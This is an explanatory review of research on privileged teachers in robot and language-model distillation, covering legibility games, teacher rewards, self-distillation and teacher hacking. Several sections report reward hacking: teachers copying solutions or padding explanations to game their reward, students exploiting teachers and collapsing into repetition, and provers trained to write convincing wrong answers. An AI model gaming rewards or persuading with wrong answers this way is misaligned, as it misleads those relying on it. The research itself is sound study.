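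### When is a teacher worth having?

In Mammadov and colleagues' comparison, direct reinforcement learning got perfect scores in Corners and TunnelVision. Behaviour cloning, DAgger, COSIL and SITT all did worse on both tasks, so the student would have been better off without these teachers. RAIL only matched direct reinforcement learning.

A teacher can contribute little in Corners and TunnelVision, because the student observes a short list of numbers (26 in Corners and 16 in TunnelVision) and doesn't have to learn to interpret images. In the two tasks with images, RAIL did better than direct reinforcement learning, scoring 0.98 to 0.78 in CollectHealth and 2,510 to 1,824 in QuarterCheetah. Direct reinforcement learning stopped after 400,000 steps in CollectHealth, so it might have caught up with more training. But DAgger, with its ordinary teacher, had already reached 0.84 there.

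Song, Rohatgi and colleagues studied this choice in *To Distill or Decide?*, using a theoretical model and simulated walking robots. They found that the better option depends on how random the underlying dynamics are. If the robot's body and surroundings respond predictably, the student can infer nearly everything the teacher knows from a short history of observations. Copying the teacher then sacrifices little performance and takes much less computation. The more random the response, the less the student can infer, and the stronger the case for learning directly from the student's observations. They also found that the best privileged policy is not always the best one to copy.

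Corners is an extreme case of a history that reveals too little, since nothing the student observes indicates the target until the student reaches it. Copying an unrestricted teacher is hopeless in that task, but direct training is easy. The humanoid robot on stepping stones is closer to the opposite case. Its depth cameras show most of what the teacher's height map contains, so copying an ordinary teacher works well.

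## Does the problem arise when language models teach language models?

Language models often learn to reason from text that another model wrote. A teacher model with the answer or a worked solution in its prompt can write correct reasoning for problems it couldn't solve unaided. The student must reason from the question alone, so this extra material is privileged information.

Relying on it causes the same trouble as in robotics. Suppose the task is to find the smallest number with some property, and the answer is 42. A teacher that has the answer can begin by testing 42, and everything it writes afterwards will be correct. The student has no reason to begin with 42, so it can't imitate that first step. The later steps look easy to copy because the text already contains the number. In Corners, too, the teacher's first move revealed the target.

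The same model can often be both teacher and student, with the solution in its prompt only when it teaches. This makes a privileged teacher easy to create, which helps explain why so much of the recent work on the problem concerns language models.

### Training a model to be legible

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in rewarding a language model for being easy to follow, though it involved no privileged information. The OpenAI team trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the models wrote solutions that people with limited time found hard to check.

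Kirchner and colleagues then trained a smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In half of its attempts, the prover was instead rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, and the verifier trained on those too. As training progressed, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the deceptive ones.

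The legible prover solved more problems than the model it started from, but fewer than a prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". It resembles the reward that the maze teacher gave up by walking around the lava, except that the verifier lacked ability rather than information.

Kirchner and colleagues' theory requires that a correct solution always earn the helpful prover more than a wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is. The verifier's opinion counts only when comparing correct solutions. Christiano's game has the same rule, since Hugh must put doing the task ahead of looking like Arthur. In their experiments, Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards that balanced correctness and persuasiveness differently.

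Later work on teachers measures whether a student can learn from the text rather than whether a person can check it. Using a teacher that starts with the solution also largely avoids the loss of accuracy, because the teacher already has the answer. But the teacher may write text that earns the reward without teaching the student anything.

### A reward for good explanations

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a teacher both a problem $q$ and its solution $s$, and trained it to write an explanation $t$ connecting the two. A student model scored each explanation and stayed fixed throughout. The teacher's reward was

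$$r=r^{SS}-\lambda\,r^{KL}$$

$$r^{SS}=\operatorname{avg}\,\log\pi_S(s\mid t,q)+\alpha\,\min\,\log\pi_S(s\mid t,q)$$

$$r^{KL}=\operatorname{avg}\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_T(t\mid s,q)\,\|\,\pi_S(t\mid q)\big)+\alpha\,\max\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_T(t\mid s,q)\,\|\,\pi_S(t\mid q)\big)$$

The averages, minimum and maximum run over tokens, the words and word pieces that a model writes one at a time. The first term, $r^{SS}$, is high when the student assigns the solution a high probability after reading the explanation. The second, $r^{KL}$, is a disagreement penalty like SITT's, but it compares tokens instead of a robot's actions. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

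Without the penalty, a teacher could copy the solution into the explanation. A student that has just read the solution predicts it almost perfectly, but learns nothing about how to find it. The penalty discourages copying because a student with only the question would be unlikely to write out the solution straight away.

The maximum term closes a different loophole, in which the teacher pads an explanation to dilute a hard leap's effect on the average. Suppose an explanation of 100 tokens contains one leap at which the disagreement is 5. The leap adds 0.05 to the average. If the teacher pads the explanation to 1,000 tokens with remarks the student finds obvious, the leap adds only 0.005, though it is just as hard to follow. The maximum term adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 at any length.

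When Cetin and colleagues trained new teachers with parts of the reward removed, both kinds of exploitation appeared. The scores below are averages over two maths benchmarks and one science benchmark, for students with 7 billion parameters. The comparison students were trained on edited reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a model nearly 100 times the size of the teacher.

| What the student trained on | Length of the reasoning | Student's score |
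|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 39.2 |
| Edited R1 reasoning | – | 46.6 |
| Teacher with the full reward | 39% longer than R1's | 49.5 |
| Teacher without the disagreement penalty | Much shorter | 34.1 |
| Teacher without the minimum and maximum | Almost twice R1's | 47.4 |

The teacher without the penalty hacked its reward by learning to repeat the solution, and its student ended up worse than before training. The teacher would have done better with no reinforcement learning. When Cetin and colleagues trained a student on the best of 16 explanations per problem from the teacher before reinforcement learning, the student improved about 90% as much as one trained on R1's reasoning.

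The padding is closer to what Mammadov and colleagues warned about, because here the teacher exploited the disagreement penalty itself by filling its explanations with steps that repeated one another. The student did only slightly worse, and the two-point drop could be due to chance, since each student answered each question only once and one benchmark has just 30 questions.

The same caution applies to the full reward's 2.9-point lead over R1. But the lead also appeared with a 32-billion-parameter student, with only 1,000 training examples, and after the students had further reinforcement learning. Even matching R1 would be impressive for a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

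This reward's weakness is that $r^{SS}$ scores the student while it can see the explanation, whereas the designer wants to know how the student will do on new problems after training. That goal is closer to the objective Warrington and colleagues gave their robot teachers. Copying the solution into the explanation raises $r^{SS}$ but makes the student do worse on new problems. Cetin and colleagues tested whether the full reward predicts an explanation's usefulness. They sorted the 16 explanations for each problem by reward, trained 16 students, one for each rank, and found a correlation of 0.89 between rank and performance. But those explanations were written before the teacher was trained on the reward, so the test can't show how well the correlation holds once a teacher is trained to maximise the reward.

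### Teacher and student in one model

Cetin and colleagues' student never changes while the teacher trains. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* describes a method closer to SITT, in which both learn together. A single network plays both parts, and only the teacher's prompt includes information from a successful attempt by a stronger model, such as the tools it called. The teacher maximises

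$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_T}[R]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)$$

where $R$ is the task reward and β is the penalty weight. The student learns from the teacher's attempts, weighted by how well they went.

The method worked well on tasks with many steps and tools. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the best version scored 44.1% on a travel-planning benchmark, compared with 27.5% for reinforcement learning without privileged information. A model that first copied the stronger model's full reasoning and then trained by reinforcement learning scored 32.3%. On customer service for a shop, the best version scored 31.1%, compared with 23.9% for reinforcement learning without privileged information and 29.1% for copying followed by reinforcement learning.

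The researchers tried β at 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. They found the penalty important for the best result in 17 of 21 configurations, but no single value was best everywhere. Both sides of the argument about SITT's λ could cite this, since the penalty is worth having but the designer has to tune it for each task.

The teacher that became almost identical to its student also comes from these experiments. This happened on the customer-service task when the privileged information was only a list of tool names. The teacher learned to ignore the list, and the result was worse than reinforcement learning without the list. But the same collapse occurred with β at zero, so the penalty can't be the whole cause. The teacher and student share one network, which probably contributed, because every update to the teacher also changes the student. The case is therefore weaker evidence against disagreement penalties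 than it first appears.

Some models initially did worse with the privileged information than without it, and had to be trained to use it. This benefit of training the teacher has no obvious counterpart in the robot experiments. A designer who puts a solution in the prompt without training the teacher may therefore get one that performs poorly and is also hard to copy.

### When the teacher just has the solution

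Many researchers leave the teacher's reward alone and use on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, the teacher gives its own probabilities for each token, and the student moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. This is DAgger with full probability distributions as labels. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with a solution added to its prompt.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that the student's loss has a part it can't remove. Let $P_T(\cdot\mid r)$ be the teacher's probabilities for the next token $Y$ when its prompt contains the reference solution $r$, and let $\bar P_T$ be their average over the solutions that the question allows. For a given question and the text so far,

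$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[D_{KL}(P_T(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,P_S)\big]=D_{KL}(\bar P_T\,\|\,P_S)+I(Y;R)$$

The best the student can do is match the teacher's average over the possible solutions, as with the robots that couldn't tell lava from path. The remaining loss is $I(Y;R)$, the mutual information between the next token and the solution. It measures how much the teacher's choice of token depends on which solution it has. If two solutions are equally likely and the teacher begins "Factor" with one and "Expand" with the other, the remaining loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the teacher would begin the same way with either solution, the remaining loss is zero.

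In their experiments, the disagreement fell for a few steps and then stayed near its starting level. It kept falling with a separate teacher that had no privileged information. The self-distilled student's accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then declined. Meanwhile, the student increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that it had never received. In one response, it treated its own calculation as possibly wrong because the result didn't match the imaginary reference.

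Yang and colleagues trace this leakage to the mutual information. The gap is constant, so it has no effect on the average gradient. But each training example also pushes the student towards the solution in that example's prompt. These pushes cancel on average, but once the student is close to $\bar P_T$, they make up most of the remaining gradient. Yang and colleagues argue that the student gradually learns from them to guess solutions from questions.

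That is a plausible account of the falling accuracy, but it doesn't fully explain the citations. The teacher's prompt always contains some reference solution. If the teacher tends to mention it, then $\bar P_T$ mentions it too, and a student that does the same is matching the average correctly. The student could then imitate the phrase perfectly, but the phrase would be false when the student uses it. Similarly, the work on travel planning and customer service found that a few tokens that referred to the privileged information, such as "hint", had very high disagreement. Penalising these tokens made little difference to the final scores, which suggests they are a symptom and not the main source of harm.

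In Yang and colleagues' remedy, the task reward determines whether each token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher affects only the size of the change. Tokens that the solution makes more probable get more credit in a correct response and less blame in a wrong one. The method averaged 56.2 across five benchmarks that combine images and reasoning, compared with 53.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning, 52.5 for self-distillation and 51.5 for the original model.

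The 2.3-point gain is surprisingly large, given that in the reported settings the teacher can change a token's credit by at most 10%, and its influence declines to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. Repeating the comparison over several training runs would help show whether the teacher accounts for the whole gain.

### Showing the teacher half the solution

Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, keeps the teacher as the student's target but weakens its dependence on the solution. One copy of the teacher sees the whole solution. Another sees only the first half of the reasoning, without the final answer. The student's target $q_\eta$ starts from the half-informed teacher, the anchor, and adds part of the difference that the rest of the solution makes, the residual:

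$$\log q_\eta=\log q_{part}+\eta\,\big(\log q_{full}-\log q_{part}\big)-C$$

The constant $C$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The number η (which Zhang writes as λ) sets how much of the residual to pass on, so 0 gives the half-informed teacher and 1 gives the fully informed one. Suppose the half-informed teacher would jump to the answer with probability 10% and the fully informed one with probability 60%. With η at 0.6, the target probability is about 35%.

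The anchor is a limit set by hand on what the teacher observes, such as hiding the target in Corners. The residual restores some of the hidden information, because a teacher with no information about where the solution is heading gives less useful guidance.

Averaged over seven benchmarks in maths, code, science and medicine, Zhang's student scored 70.3. Students of the fully informed and half-informed teachers scored 67.9 and 65.2. The results for different values of η make the advantage in maths less certain:

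| η | MATH500 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| 0.6 | 71.6 | 57.5 |
| 0.8 | 74.6 | 55.0 |
| 1.0 (fully informed teacher) | 71.8 | 55.0 |
| 1.2 | 69.0 | 50.0 |

The scores in the main results, 74.6 on MATH500 and 57.5 on AMC23, match two different values of η. No single value beat the fully informed teacher on both benchmarks. AMC23 is so small that one problem is worth 2.5 points.

The method did reduce leakage. Zhang counted the times a student skipped ahead to something it had no basis for, such as a reference solution it couldn't see. At the end of training, the method's student did this 18 times, compared with 23 for the student of the fully informed teacher. Averaged over all 21 checkpoints, the counts were 7.5 and 13.0, a larger relative reduction. But the final count of 18 is more than twice the method's average, so leakage may have been growing even with the anchor.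 The method also has to run the teacher twice for every token.

### Students that exploit their teachers

A student can also game the teacher's signal by finding bad text that the signal favours. This can happen without privileged information or any change to the teacher's reward.

*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (2025) tests this in a controlled setting. The researchers trained a teacher to imitate an oracle, a language model they treated as the truth, and then trained a student to imitate the teacher. By comparing the student with the oracle, they could tell whether it was learning the truth or only the teacher's mistakes.

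When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, it began to exploit the teacher's flaws. Generating new examples during training largely prevented this, and the researchers identify variety in the data as the main reason. The student's progress also stopped following its usual mathematical curve when the exploitation began, so a designer might be able to detect the exploitation without an oracle.

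Fresh examples are not always enough. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which the student wrote new responses throughout training. They point out that on-policy distillation is a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher's log probability for each token acts as a reward, with a bonus for keeping the student's choices varied. Because the student writes the responses, the teacher is scoring text that it might never write itself.

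In one pairing this worked well, and the student's accuracy on competition maths rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. In another, a teacher with 4 billion parameters taught a student with 1.7 billion that had no previous training in following instructions or reasoning step by step:

| | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 19.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Responses cut off at the length limit | 2.1% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
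| Severe repetition | 0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

The training loss settled as smoothly in the collapsed pairing as in the successful one, so it did not reveal the failure. Cui and colleagues found the cause by using the teacher's score to rank responses the student had produced before training. In the successful pairing, the top-ranked responses were more often correct. In the collapsed one, they were the longest and most repetitive, and almost none were correct. Such responses were rare at first, but training made them common.

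Repetition probably scores well because it is so predictable. The score for each token is the teacher's log probability minus the student's. In ordinary text, a weak student often picks tokens to which the teacher gives low probability, so its average score is negative. Once a response starts repeating itself, both models give the next token a probability near one, so the score is close to zero, which is about the best average the student can get. Similarly, a robot's teacher and student can easily agree if both stand still.

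The most direct remedy was to mask every response that reached the length limit, so that it didn't count towards training. The student still began to fail in the same way, but then recovered. The mask raised its average over four maths benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of its responses still counted. Using a larger teacher without the mask barely helped, as the average was 10.5% with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, compared with 10.2% with the 4-billion-parameter one.

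Starting from a student that had already trained on worked examples did better still, at 16.4%. That student rarely wrote the repetitive responses that the teacher overrated, so training had few of them to amplify. It also started out stronger, so the higher score can't be credited entirely to avoiding the collapse.

Cui and colleagues did not reward their teachers for being imitable, and the students still collapsed. Leaving the teacher's reward unchanged therefore prevents the teacher from exploiting an added term, but the student can still exploit the teacher. The mask also addresses only one symptom. It would not help with a short, bad response that the teacher scored highly, and with a teacher of 8 billion parameters it raised the average by only half a point.
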